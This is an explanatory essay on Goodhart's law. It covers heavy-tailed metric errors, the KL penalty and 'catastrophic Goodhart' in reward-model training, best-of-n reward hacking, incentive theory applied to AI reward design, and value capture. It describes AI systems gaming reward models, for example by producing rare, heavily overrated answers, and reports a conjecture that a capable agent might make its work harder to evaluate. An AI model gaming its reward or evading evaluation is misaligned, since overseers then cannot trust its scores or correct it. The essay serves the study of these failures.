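With normal errors, an error of 5 is about 110 times rarer than an error of 4, so almost no bad essays reach a cut-off of 5. With exponential errors, each extra point makes an error about 2.7 times rarer at any cut-off, so raising the cut-off achieves nothing after a certain point. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99. A very high score then shows only that the error was enormous, and the share of good essays falls back towards the school's original 50%.

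El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derived the same patterns for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1. They examine how the correlation between target and metric among the top-scoring outcomes changes as selection gets stricter. Under their *weak* Goodhart's law, the correlation goes to zero and further selection is useless, while under their *strong* law it turns negative and further selection does harm. Exponential errors give the weak law. When the errors and the target are both normal, the correlation fades extremely slowly, which gives a very weak version of that law. Errors that follow a power law, like the heavy-tailed error in the table, give the strong law.

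Their results suggest that even a high correlation permits little selection when errors are heavy-tailed. As a rough rule, at a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half of outcomes could be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But this rule comes from a model in which the target can't exceed 1. In another of their examples, the target also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's. Under the rule, the limit would have been about the top one in 256 outcomes, but harm began only at about the top one in four million. If the target's tail is heavier than the error's, the metric remains an excellent guide at the extremes, because a very high score then usually means a very high target value.

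### Why independent errors have a floor

In the last column of the table, the share of good essays falls a long way but never below 50%. Errors that are independent of the target can't push it any lower, whatever their distribution. With such errors, the probability that an essay with true value v gets through is the probability that its error is at least t − v. This never falls as v rises, so selection never favours worse essays over better ones, and the average value of the essays kept is at least the average of them all. The same lower bound holds for best-of-n selection, because a better essay is always at least as likely to win.

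So when errors are independent, even the strong law can only erase the gains from earlier selection and waste the resources spent on selecting. A school does worse than a random choice only if the errors trade off against the target, so that bad essays are more likely than good ones to get large errors in their favour. This can easily happen, because padding raises an essay's mark while lowering its quality. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the fixed budget creates the trade-off, since the optimiser raises the score by reducing the attributes that the metric omits. The random-choice floor also applies only to selection from a fixed pool of essays, and the pool can get worse once pupils start writing for the rubric.

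El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when a metric's errors depend on the target, stricter selection on the metric can lower the average target value without limit. In their example, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the target, but their tails are heavier where the target is lower. Checking the average and variance of the errors at each level would not reveal the problem.

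El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the algorithm has been showing. The metric underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the correlation between metric and target was 0.8. The setting with the highest metric gave the user a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting gave 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as strong evidence about real platforms, but its errors became heavy-tailed because the algorithm changed the user, without anyone choosing them to be.

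Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens without independence in two cases. In the first, target and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among outcomes that score above a high cut-off m, the average target is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = b and c = 0, this equals half the cut-off, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. The target then rises without limit even though its correlation with the metric among top scorers approaches zero, which they call the *benign* law.

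If the error varies more than the target, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so outcomes scoring above a high cut-off tend to be worse than average. But a + c is also the covariance between target and metric across all outcomes. If it is negative, higher scores tend to go with lower true values in ordinary cases too, and anyone who compared a sample of scores with true values would notice. So when the target and error are jointly normal, a metric that works well in ordinary cases can't become harmful at the extremes.

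In their second case it can. The target follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the target is smallest. As selection gets stricter, the average target falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. (Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for this outcome, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang's return to the average counts as weak in their terms.) The decline is faster when the tail is lighter. Outcomes that score above 30 have an average target of about 1/900 if the error's density falls with the cube of its size, and about 1/27,000 if it falls with the fourth power. The weight of the tail is therefore a poor guide to the harm when errors depend on the target.

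### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise it for moving far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. They hope this keeps the trained model where the reward model is fairly accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can't guarantee this if the reward is heavy-tailed.

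A model can raise its average score with little divergence from the original model by behaving normally nearly all the time and occasionally producing an absurdly overrated answer. Suppose the original model's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³. In one case out of 100, the new model gives an answer that scores over 1,000, and otherwise it behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives an answer that scores over a million in one case out of 100,000, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. If the original scores followed a normal distribution with the same spread, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

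If the target is light-tailed, a model that has barely moved from the original has nearly the same average target value. It can therefore earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name is a little misleading, because the model is also hardly worse than the original. They acknowledge that other kinds of models also score well, and that training may not find this kind.

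They also prove that if error and target are independent and light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can raise the average target to any level. They prove similar results for keeping only outcomes above a cut-off, where heavy-tailed errors return the target to its average, as in the table of essays.

The independence of errors from quality matters a lot here, and requiring only that errors average zero at each level of quality isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the target is normal with standard deviation 1. The metric is exact for outcomes worth less than −1 or more than 1, and adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to those in between. Only about one outcome in a billion is truly worth 6 or more, but outcomes between −1 and 1 score that high through error about a million times as often. Kwa and colleagues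 say the average target value approaches 0 as the cut-off score rises. It actually approaches 1, because outcomes near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, but with either limit, raising the cut-off eventually stops improving the target.

They then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, to see whether their scores were heavy-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, so this strategy wouldn't have worked on this reward model.

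This result makes the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in their own reward models harder to explain. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the target, the target should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors depend on the target, because answers that the reward model greatly overrates also have features that people dislike. They also say that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

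### The possible curves for best-of-n

Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of answers by score, so its results depend on how the target varies along that ranking. According to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the average target can change in four ways as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. How the target varies at the very top of the ranking determines whether the average ends up rising or falling. If the target falls as the score rises there, the average will eventually fall as n grows, however good the metric is elsewhere.

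Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded target, but it also requires the target to change direction at most once along the ranking. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of answers are bad, those from the 50th to the 90th percentile are good, the next 9.9% are bad and the top 0.1% are good. A single draw is good 40% of the time. The highest-scoring of 3 draws is good 61% of the time, the highest of 50 only 5%, and the highest of 5,000 over 99%. The values El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated for a log-normal error, which has a moderately heavy tail, also rose, fell and rose again, though they couldn't prove the pattern and warn that the computations may be unreliable. A fall in the target therefore doesn't prove that more selection would lower it further.

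In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the metric accurate except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true value. Even when only the top 5% were affected, always choosing the highest-scoring of n answers became a poor strategy at around n = 50. From there on, a softer rule, which picks at random but favours higher scores, did about 10% better. They also give an algorithm that estimates where the target peaks. It needs a sample of answers with both metric scores and true scores, so it works only if somebody can measure the target at least once.

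### A geometric account from reinforcement learning

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall of the target geometrically. It describes an AI system's behaviour by how often the system takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points the system can reach form a solid with flat faces. A reward function gives each coordinate a fixed weight, so it corresponds to a direction in this space. The true reward and the metric are two directions with an angle between them.

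In a simplified two-dimensional version, x can be anything from 0 to 1 and y anything from 0 to 3. The metric is x + y, the true reward is 5x − y, and the angle between their directions is about 56 degrees. Starting from (0, 0), an optimiser that always takes the steepest route up the metric moves diagonally to (1, 1), and the true reward rises from 0 to 4. There x reaches its maximum, but increasing y still raises the metric, so the optimiser moves along the boundary to (1, 3), and the true reward falls to 2.

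Sliding along the boundary can still raise the true reward. If the true reward is 5x + y, about 34 degrees from the metric, the same slide raises it from 6 to 8. As long as the angle is under 90 degrees, the first stretch, before optimisation reaches a boundary, always raises the true reward. Each boundary then changes the direction of travel, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This becomes more likely as optimisation continues and as the angle grows.

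Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, took one as the true reward and blended the two to make metrics at various distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 experiments. A reader commenting on the LessWrong page *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* objects that picking reward functions at random is an extremely dubious assumption, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Blending gave the experiments a wide range of angles, but the 19.3% still depends on how the researchers built their metrics, so it doesn't estimate how often carefully designed metrics would fail this way.

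They also derived a rule for when to stop optimising, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the metric and the true reward. The optimiser divides the metric's current rate of increase, per unit of distance travelled, by the fastest possible rate, and stops when the ratio drops below the sine of that limit. Beyond that point, at least one reward function within the permitted angle would be falling.

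In the two-dimensional example, the ratio is 1 on the diagonal and 0.71 along the boundary. If the designer knows only that the angle is at most 60 degrees, whose sine is 0.87, the rule stops the optimiser at (1, 1). This avoids the fall from 4 to 2 if the true reward is 5x − y, but misses the rise from 6 to 8 if it is 5x + y. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than the designer believes, the rule may give no protection.

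### When an apparent failure is the best choice

Some behaviour that looks like a failure of the metric is the best anyone could do with the information available. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that can move between a left, a middle and a right square. There is a 50.1% chance that its designers want it on the left and a 49.9% chance that they want it on the right, and it can't find out which. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Staying left earns 0.501 points per turn on average, while shuttling between the two ends earns about 0.25, since the robot spends half its time in the middle. The policy still seems wrong, because a tiny difference in probability makes the other possibility irrelevant, but people who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to it before they knew which side was likelier.

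Armstrong argues that people fear such behaviour because they know something about their values that they haven't told the robot. They may know that each addition of the same good thing is worth less, so that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. If each extra turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot's best policy is to keep returning to both sides. They may also know that their real goal is complicated, while the robot's method of learning favours simple goals or gives the real one no probability. Armstrong thinks this last problem is the hardest to fix. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the argument assumes the robot can't learn more about what people want. If it can, committing to the most likely goal or to an average of the possible goals is almost always worse than finding out what they want, and Armstrong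 agreed.

This explains why errors that average zero didn't prevent failure in the examples by Kwa and by El-Mhamdi and Hoang. Their metrics were right on average for outcomes of each *quality*, but a person who chooses by score needs a metric that is right on average for outcomes of each *score*. If essays marked 6 are worth 6 on average, and the same holds for every other mark, choosing the essay with the highest mark is the best policy even when individual marks are wrong. Armstrong's robot has a metric of this kind, provided its probabilities reflect everything its designers know.

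### Why ordinary cases may not reassure

People who think failure is certain can accept all these theorems and still doubt that real metrics meet the favourable conditions. A strong optimiser looks for high scores, and so for the largest errors in a metric's favour, however rare they are. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that where behaviour can vary freely, there is almost always some change that raises the score and lowers the target.

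Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the conditions for a good result are narrow and that nobody can tell in advance where a metric will break down, and they conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation. The conditions are demanding, because many of the favourable results depend on independence, which is a strong assumption. But being unable to rule out a breakdown isn't evidence that one is likely. The claim that nobody can locate the breaking point is also too strong for some settings. Khalaf's algorithm estimates it from a sample of true scores, and Karwowski's rule stops before it if given a limit on the angle. The argument is stronger for very capable AI systems, because their developers may have neither the sample nor the limit.

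Random checks can miss a rare but serious error, like the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' example. For best-of-n selection, a better test is to run the search at full strength several times and have somebody read the winning answers. Training is harder to test this way because it changes what the system tends to produce. An answer that the original model would give once in a billion attempts can become common.

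## The case that imperfect metrics are worth using with weaker incentives

When pay depends on a metric, people work harder but direct some of their effort away from its best use. Economists call this *distortion* and weigh it against the extra effort. An employer can reduce distortion by weakening the incentive, and sometimes the best choice is not to tie pay to the metric at all.

### When tasks compete for the same hours

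In the standard economic theory of incentives, paying for measured output makes people work harder but also exposes their income to luck, so the best contract mixes salary and bonus. The theory couldn't explain why so many employees get a fixed wage even when good measures of their output exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by pointing out that most jobs involve several tasks.

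One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they thought teachers paid by scores would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good speaking and writing.

In the main version of the model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total effort. People work willingly up to a point, so a fixed wage still gets some work done. If the employer adds a bonus proportional to measured performance, the worker puts each hour where it pays most. If only one of two tasks can be measured, every hour goes to that task, however small the bonus.

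Suppose a teacher willingly works 40 hours a week, and the value of the teaching is the square root of the product of the hours spent on basic skills and the hours spent on everything else. On a fixed wage, the teacher doesn't mind how the hours are divided and follows the school's request for 20 of each, which gives a value of 20. A bonus for test scores might raise the total to 50 hours, but all 50 go to basic skills and the value falls to zero.

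Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the work is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, though delays are common and very disruptive. A homeowner who paid for speed might get less care and less helpful advice. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality.

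The result is this extreme because hours in the model are perfectly interchangeable. If the tasks compete only partly, and the measured one is measured exactly, the best bonus for an extra unit of measured work is the value of that work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an hour of either kind of teaching is worth 1. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero. But if good basic skills make the other teaching easier, and each extra hour leads the teacher to do half an hour more of it, the best bonus is 1.5. Setting the right incentive for a task therefore requires knowing how it affects the other tasks.

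Business schools face the same competition between tasks. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) cites the University of Rochester's business school, which changed its evaluation and rewards in the early 1990s to improve teaching. Teaching quality rose significantly, but research output fell.

### Changing the job instead of the pay

Besides weakening the bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else does the rest. One teacher could earn a large bonus for teaching basic skills while another led discussions on a fixed wage, so the bonus couldn't draw effort away from discussions. In their model, the work should be split this way even between two equally able workers, with more work and stronger incentives for the one whose output is easier to measure. They admit that the model exaggerates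 how freely an employer can divide tasks. A factory can't make one worker responsible for speed and another for quality if both depend on how the same person does the work.

An employer can also make neglected work more attractive by restricting the activities that compete with it. Many offices ban personal phone calls, because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of, say, 2% of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such bans should be more common when performance is hard to measure, since a salesperson on commission already has a reason to keep calls short, while a clerk on a fixed wage does not. They see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement. Sometimes it may be better to ban a valuable activity that people tend to overdo than a less valuable one.

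How strong incentives can safely be also depends on ownership. Around 1990, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that strong rewards for current sales are fairly safe for franchisees, who lose their own money if they neglect the restaurant's long-term value. A manager with the same rewards could raise sales now and leave the company with a run-down restaurant.

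A supervisor's judgement may cover parts of a job that no metric measures. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which pays workers for each piece they produce. But about half of a worker's pay is a bonus that depends on how cooperative, innovative and dependable the supervisor thinks the worker is.

A more recent proposal is to choose people who care about what the metric captures poorly. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) considers a company that wants both profit and social impact but can measure profit much better than impact. The company may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than its investors do, because it can then reward profit strongly without drawing too much effort away from impact.

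### Distortion as an angle

How weak an incentive should be depends on the metric. In 1992 the economist George Baker analysed how pay distorts effort when it depends on an imperfect measure. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes metrics by two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion here is the angle between two directions, one showing how much each kind of effort adds to the target and the other how much it adds to the metric.

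Gibbons gives a version with two kinds of effort, where the cost of each is half the square of its amount. Suppose a teacher can put effort into lessons and into keeping struggling pupils in the class. A unit of either adds 1 to the target, which is the value produced, so the target weights are (1, 1). The surplus is this value minus the total cost of effort. It is highest at one unit of each effort, where the value is 2, the cost is ½ + ½ = 1 and the surplus is 1. Without pay, the teacher in this model does nothing and the surplus is 0.

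The school can't observe effort, so it pays the teacher b for each point of a metric. The teacher then chooses an amount of each kind of effort equal to b times its weight in the metric. If the metric is the average mark of pupils who were never likely to leave, its weights are (1, 0). At full-strength pay (b = 1), the teacher puts one unit of effort into lessons and none into keeping pupils, which gives a value of 1, a cost of 0.5 and a surplus of 0.5. That is half of the best possible surplus, even though the metric leaves out half of what the school wants.

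Suppose the metric is the average mark of everyone who sits the exam. Keeping a struggling pupil lowers that average, so the weights might be (1, −0.5). With b = 0.4, the teacher puts 0.4 into lessons and −0.2 into keeping pupils, where the negative number means effort spent pushing struggling pupils out. The value is 0.2, the cost is 0.1, and the surplus is 0.1.

| Pay per point of the metric (b) | Surplus with metric weights (1, 0) | Surplus with metric weights (1, −0.5) |
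| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.50 |

For target weights (f₁, f₂) and metric weights (g₁, g₂), the surplus is highest at

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²)

This equals the length of the target's arrow divided by the length of the metric's arrow, times the cosine of the angle between them. The lengths are only a matter of units, since a school that doubles every mark can halve the pay per mark. The angle limits what any strength of pay can achieve, because the largest possible surplus, as a share of the ideal, is the square of the cosine. The metric that ignores struggling pupils is 45 degrees from the target, so it can achieve at most half of the ideal surplus. The one that penalises keeping them is about 72 degrees away, which lowers the limit to a tenth. At 90 degrees the metric is useless, as Jaag (2006) notes in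 *Teacher Incentives* for pay based on test scores. Beyond 90 degrees, any reward for a higher score does harm.

In the last column, pay stronger than 0.8 is harmful because the effort costs more than it produces. At b = 1, for example, the work is worth 0.5 but costs 0.625. The target still rises as pay gets stronger, so this isn't overoptimisation. Gibbons's model has none of the boundaries that can make the target fall in Karwowski and colleagues' account. Gibbons also points out that his cost formula keeps the two kinds of effort from competing for attention. When they compete, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a metric can lower the target just by ignoring one task.

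The numbers depend on two other assumptions. If the teacher had no way to push pupils out, effort on keeping them would fall no lower than zero, and the exam average would yield a surplus of 0.5, the same as the other metric. Assuming that teachers make no effort without a bonus also makes incentive pay look better than it is, because many would do a good deal of both kinds of work anyway.

### Correlation, risk and a second metric

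A metric should be judged by whether paying people for it leads them to do valuable things. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, explains why judging it by how closely it has followed the target in the past can mislead. A company's earnings and its share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only what managers do for the short run, so a manager whose pay depends on earnings has no reason to invest for the long run.

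Baker's other property, risk, can make a less distorted metric the worse choice. As Jaag summarises the argument, employers usually have to choose between metrics with high risk and low distortion and those with low risk and high distortion. A school could pay teachers according to how their pupils' lives are going at 30, which might reflect everything the school cares about, but their pay would depend mostly on luck.

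In standard theory, the cost of this risk is ½rb²σ², where r measures the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the luck in the metric. If rσ² = 2 for a perfectly aligned metric, with weights (1, 1), the best pay strength b and the surplus both fall from 1 to 0.5. The school gets the same surplus from the metric that ignores struggling pupils, if that metric involves no luck.

A second metric can remove distortion completely, even if it is also distorted. Thiele cites earlier work showing that this is possible with enough suitable measures. In the example, the school could pay 3 for each point of the first metric and deduct 2 for each point of the exam average. The teacher's reward would then be 3 − 2 = 1 for lessons and −2 × −0.5 = 1 for keeping pupils, which matches the target. Deducting pay for a high exam average works because the gap between the two averages shows whether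 struggling pupils stayed. However, such large opposing payments would also magnify the effect of any luck in the marks.

### Applying the multitask model to AI

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. Both are incomplete because neither can specify the right behaviour in every situation. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats reward design as an optimisation problem in which the developer accounts for the model's response.

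In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has several dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
5. Tools interact, so the number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

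The agent acts partly on the evaluation and partly on the developer's true goals, to the extent that it has absorbed them. The evaluation's share is λ, a number between 0 and 1. Its effective weight on an evaluated dimension is λ times the dimension's weight in the reward plus (1 − λ) times its true weight. On a dimension that the evaluation misses, the effective weight is only (1 − λ) times the true weight. Wang and Huang's *distortion index* is the effective weight divided by the true weight, and they suggest computing it before release. Developers can calculate the reward weights directly from the reward model, but they would have to estimate the true weights by asking experts or users.

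Suppose accuracy, friendliness and admitting uncertainty each have a true weight of 1. The reward gives accuracy a weight of 1 and friendliness a weight of 2 but doesn't cover admitting uncertainty, and λ = 0.5. The indices are then 1, 1.5 and 0.5. If quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, an agent with 3 units of effort spends about 0.86 on accuracy, 1.93 on friendliness and 0.21 on admitting uncertainty. Total quality is about 2.78, compared with 3 for the ideal split of one unit each.

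An evaluated dimension with an index above 1 can get too little effort, although Wang and Huang state that it gets too much. This can happen because extra effort on one dimension has to come from another. If the reward's weight on accuracy rose to 1.1, accuracy's index would be 1.05, but it would still get only 0.92 units of effort, less than the ideal 1.

They base their claim that reward hacking is inevitable on Proposition 1, that total quality always falls short of the ideal. This is a much weaker result than showing that the optimiser makes things worse than having no optimiser. In their model, zero effort gives zero quality and every dimension has a positive weight, so any effort is better than none. Even if the agent in the example ignored the developer's goals completely, total quality would be 2.32. The model has no equivalent of the teacher who pushes pupils out, or of the omitted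 attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser drives below their starting level.

The model also leaves out the extra effort that rewards can produce, which economists weigh against distortion. Its agent always uses its whole budget, so a reward can only redirect effort. With no evaluation, every effective weight would be the true weight times (1 − λ), and the agent would divide its effort perfectly. Real developers use rewards because AI models don't behave perfectly without them.

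### Does distortion grow with the number of tools?

Wang and Huang show in Proposition 2 that evaluation coverage shrinks as the number of tools grows, provided that resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of that number. If every pair of tools interacts, one check per tool covers 18% of the 55 quality dimensions for 10 tools and 2% of the 5,050 for 100 tools. If only a tenth of the pairs interact, coverage falls from 69% for 10 tools to 17% for 100.

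They then infer that distortion grows as coverage shrinks. Proposition 1 doesn't establish this, and the perfect result with no evaluation is a counterexample. Suppose every pair interacts, all dimensions have a true weight of 1, λ is 0.5 and quality is again the square root of effort. If each check has a reward weight of 1, the agent loses 5% of the ideal quality with 10 tools but only 1% with 100, because so little of the reward pulls it away from its other goals. If the reward's total weight instead grows with the number of dimensions, each check has a weight of 5.5 with 10 tools and 50.5 with 100, and the losses are 31% and 73%. More tools can therefore make distortion much worse, but only if the pressure on the few checked dimensions increases.

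A developer might try to avoid the problem by using one reward model to judge an agent's whole performance. Wang and Huang argue that this loses the most information, because a single score covers only one dimension. But the perfectly aligned metric in Gibbons's model, with weights (1, 1), is also a single score, and it causes no distortion. A broad judgement fails if its weights are wrong, and we can't conclude that they are wrong just because it produces a single score.

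### Who sets the strength of the incentive?

The economists' advice assumes that someone controls how strongly the metric affects people, but often no one does. A head teacher can't decide how much parents or universities care about exam results. Removing a bonus may not remove the incentive either, because, as Ridgway remarked, staff read even a measure meant only to inform them as a statement of what matters.

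AI systems have no salary to adjust. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive, however it is described, has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem. So telling a model that its score matters less won't help if training still rewards the score just as strongly.

Mistakes in setting the strength of an incentive also do more harm when the optimiser is more capable. If effort in Gibbons's model becomes ten times easier, the exam average still becomes harmful at a pay strength of 0.8, but the loss at full-strength pay grows from 0.125 to 1.25. The gain at the best strength also grows tenfold. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial argument, that beyond some level of capability an agent would start using resources to make its work harder to evaluate, and that the developer could then be worse off with a more capable agent.

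Economists can reply that employers adjust incentives all the time and don't need to get them exactly right. In Gibbons's model, any incentive less than twice as strong as the best one is better than none, provided the angle is under 90 degrees. In 1992 the retailer Sears abolished commission in its car-repair shops after mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs. *Performance Measure Properties* (2006), a study of managers' pay at car dealerships, found that dealerships put more weight on measures with less distortion, less uncontrollable risk and less room for manipulation. They also used rewards decided afterwards, such as promotions, to deter manipulation. These choices fit the theory, although they don't prove that the dealerships found the best strength for their incentives.

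Employers who can't weaken incentives can still divide jobs differently or ban some activities. AI developers can stop training early or penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour.

This argument is weaker when several parties reward the same metric independently. Suppose the government, parents and the school each reward the teacher for the exam average, which has weights (1, −0.5), at a strength of 0.3. Any one of these rewards alone would produce a surplus of about 0.09. Together they have a strength of 0.9, which lowers the surplus to about −0.06.

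## The case that scoring changes values before anyone games the score

The economists who advise weakening incentives assume that people's aims stay the same whatever their employer measures. Some philosophers and sociologists reject this assumption. They think people who are scored for long enough start to want the score itself, so a metric can do harm even when no bonus depends on it and nobody cheats.

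Gibbons's model can show how much this might matter. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary cares about what the school really wants, and for that reason alone puts one unit of effort into lessons and one into keeping struggling pupils. This gives the highest possible surplus, 1. The staff then start comparing exam averages, which again have weights of 1 for lessons and −0.5 for keeping struggling pupils, and the teacher gradually adopts the average as a personal goal. Halfway through, the teacher still puts 1 into lessons but only 0.25 into keeping pupils, and the surplus is 0.72. A teacher who cares only about the average behaves as if on full-strength pay for it, and the surplus is −0.13. The school can't fix this by weakening a bonus, because it never paid anyone for exam results.

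### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this kind of change *value capture* and, in a 2024 paper of that name, gives three conditions for it. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, present a simplified, often numerical, version of one of those values. The person or group then lets that version dominate their reasoning in that part of life, without adapting it to their own situation.

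In Nguyen's first example, a relative went on holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends wouldn't go to the opera, because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's total. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps were the only one of the three with a clear number.

Many uses of metrics fall outside the definition because people can still set the number aside when it conflicts with their fuller values. Someone who wants to be healthier can aim for a daily step count, ask after a few months whether they feel any better, and drop the target if they don't. Someone who wants to work on immigration reform can look for a highly ranked law school, because rank brings influence, and still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better.

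A metric can replace only the way people apply their values, and they may not notice. Nguyen calls this *application capture*. He describes academics who sincerely say they value truth and understanding but judge each of their papers by its citations and the journal's rank. Governments can do something similar. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Nguyen, citing the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, says governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it.

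Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) opens with his own case, which 99% Invisible's *The Score* retells. His colleagues talked about philosophy in terms of journal rankings, and he came to assume that success meant climbing them. After ten years he was so bored by his papers that he nearly left the profession. He still catches himself wanting to cut his child's screen time, even though his own total once rose sharply because he was reading two translations of Kant on a tablet.

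### Why numbers that travel lose their context

Sociologists call comparing different things on a common metric *commensuration*. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder look back on their research on commensuration and rankings. Commensuration gives power to whoever chooses the common metric, because they also decide which differences count. People who call something incommensurable, such as a burial ground in the path of a dam, are refusing to let others trade it against money.

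The historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), on which Nguyen relies heavily, explains why large institutions prefer such metrics. One of its examples is the hide, an old English measure of land equal to the amount needed to support an average family. Suppose a hide is 5 acres in a river valley and 40 acres in dry hills. A king who gives two soldiers 10 acres each has given the one in the valley two hides and the one in the hills a quarter of a hide. The hide is the better guide to what the land is worth to a family, but only people who know the local soil, weather and game can say how big a hide is, whereas a clerk in the capital can check acres.

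The clerk may also have reason to distrust the locals, since an official who decides the size of a hide can give friends generous ones. Porter argues that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgement, because a calculation looks less like a personal choice. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost–benefit analysis while powerful opponents were challenging its dams and waterways. On this account, institutions often adopt a number because people who distrust one another can all accept it, even if an expert's judgement would be better informed.

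School grades have a similar history. According to research by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, which Nguyen cites, American grading began as a low-stakes practice that differed from school to school. Administrators and employers wanted grades they could interpret without knowing the teacher, so schools standardised them. A teacher's written comments can praise an essay's originality, criticise its clarity, and give a future nurse different advice from a future lawyer, but an admissions officer can't sort thousands of comments in a spreadsheet.

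Nguyen concludes that institutional metrics make poor personal goals for the same reasons they suit institutions: they are narrow, they don't change from place to place, and they leave nothing to interpret. He doesn't assume that anyone wants to manipulate people, since even a well-meaning charity has to manage information.

Letting people choose their own metrics solves only part of the problem, because they may still be limited to goals that everyone can count. Nguyen tells a slightly fictionalised story about humanities staff at his university who agreed on goals for defending their departments, namely 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work and a range of intellectual interests, but a changing group of representatives couldn't have tracked either over the years. He calls this *value swamping*.

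### Does the metric miss what people value?

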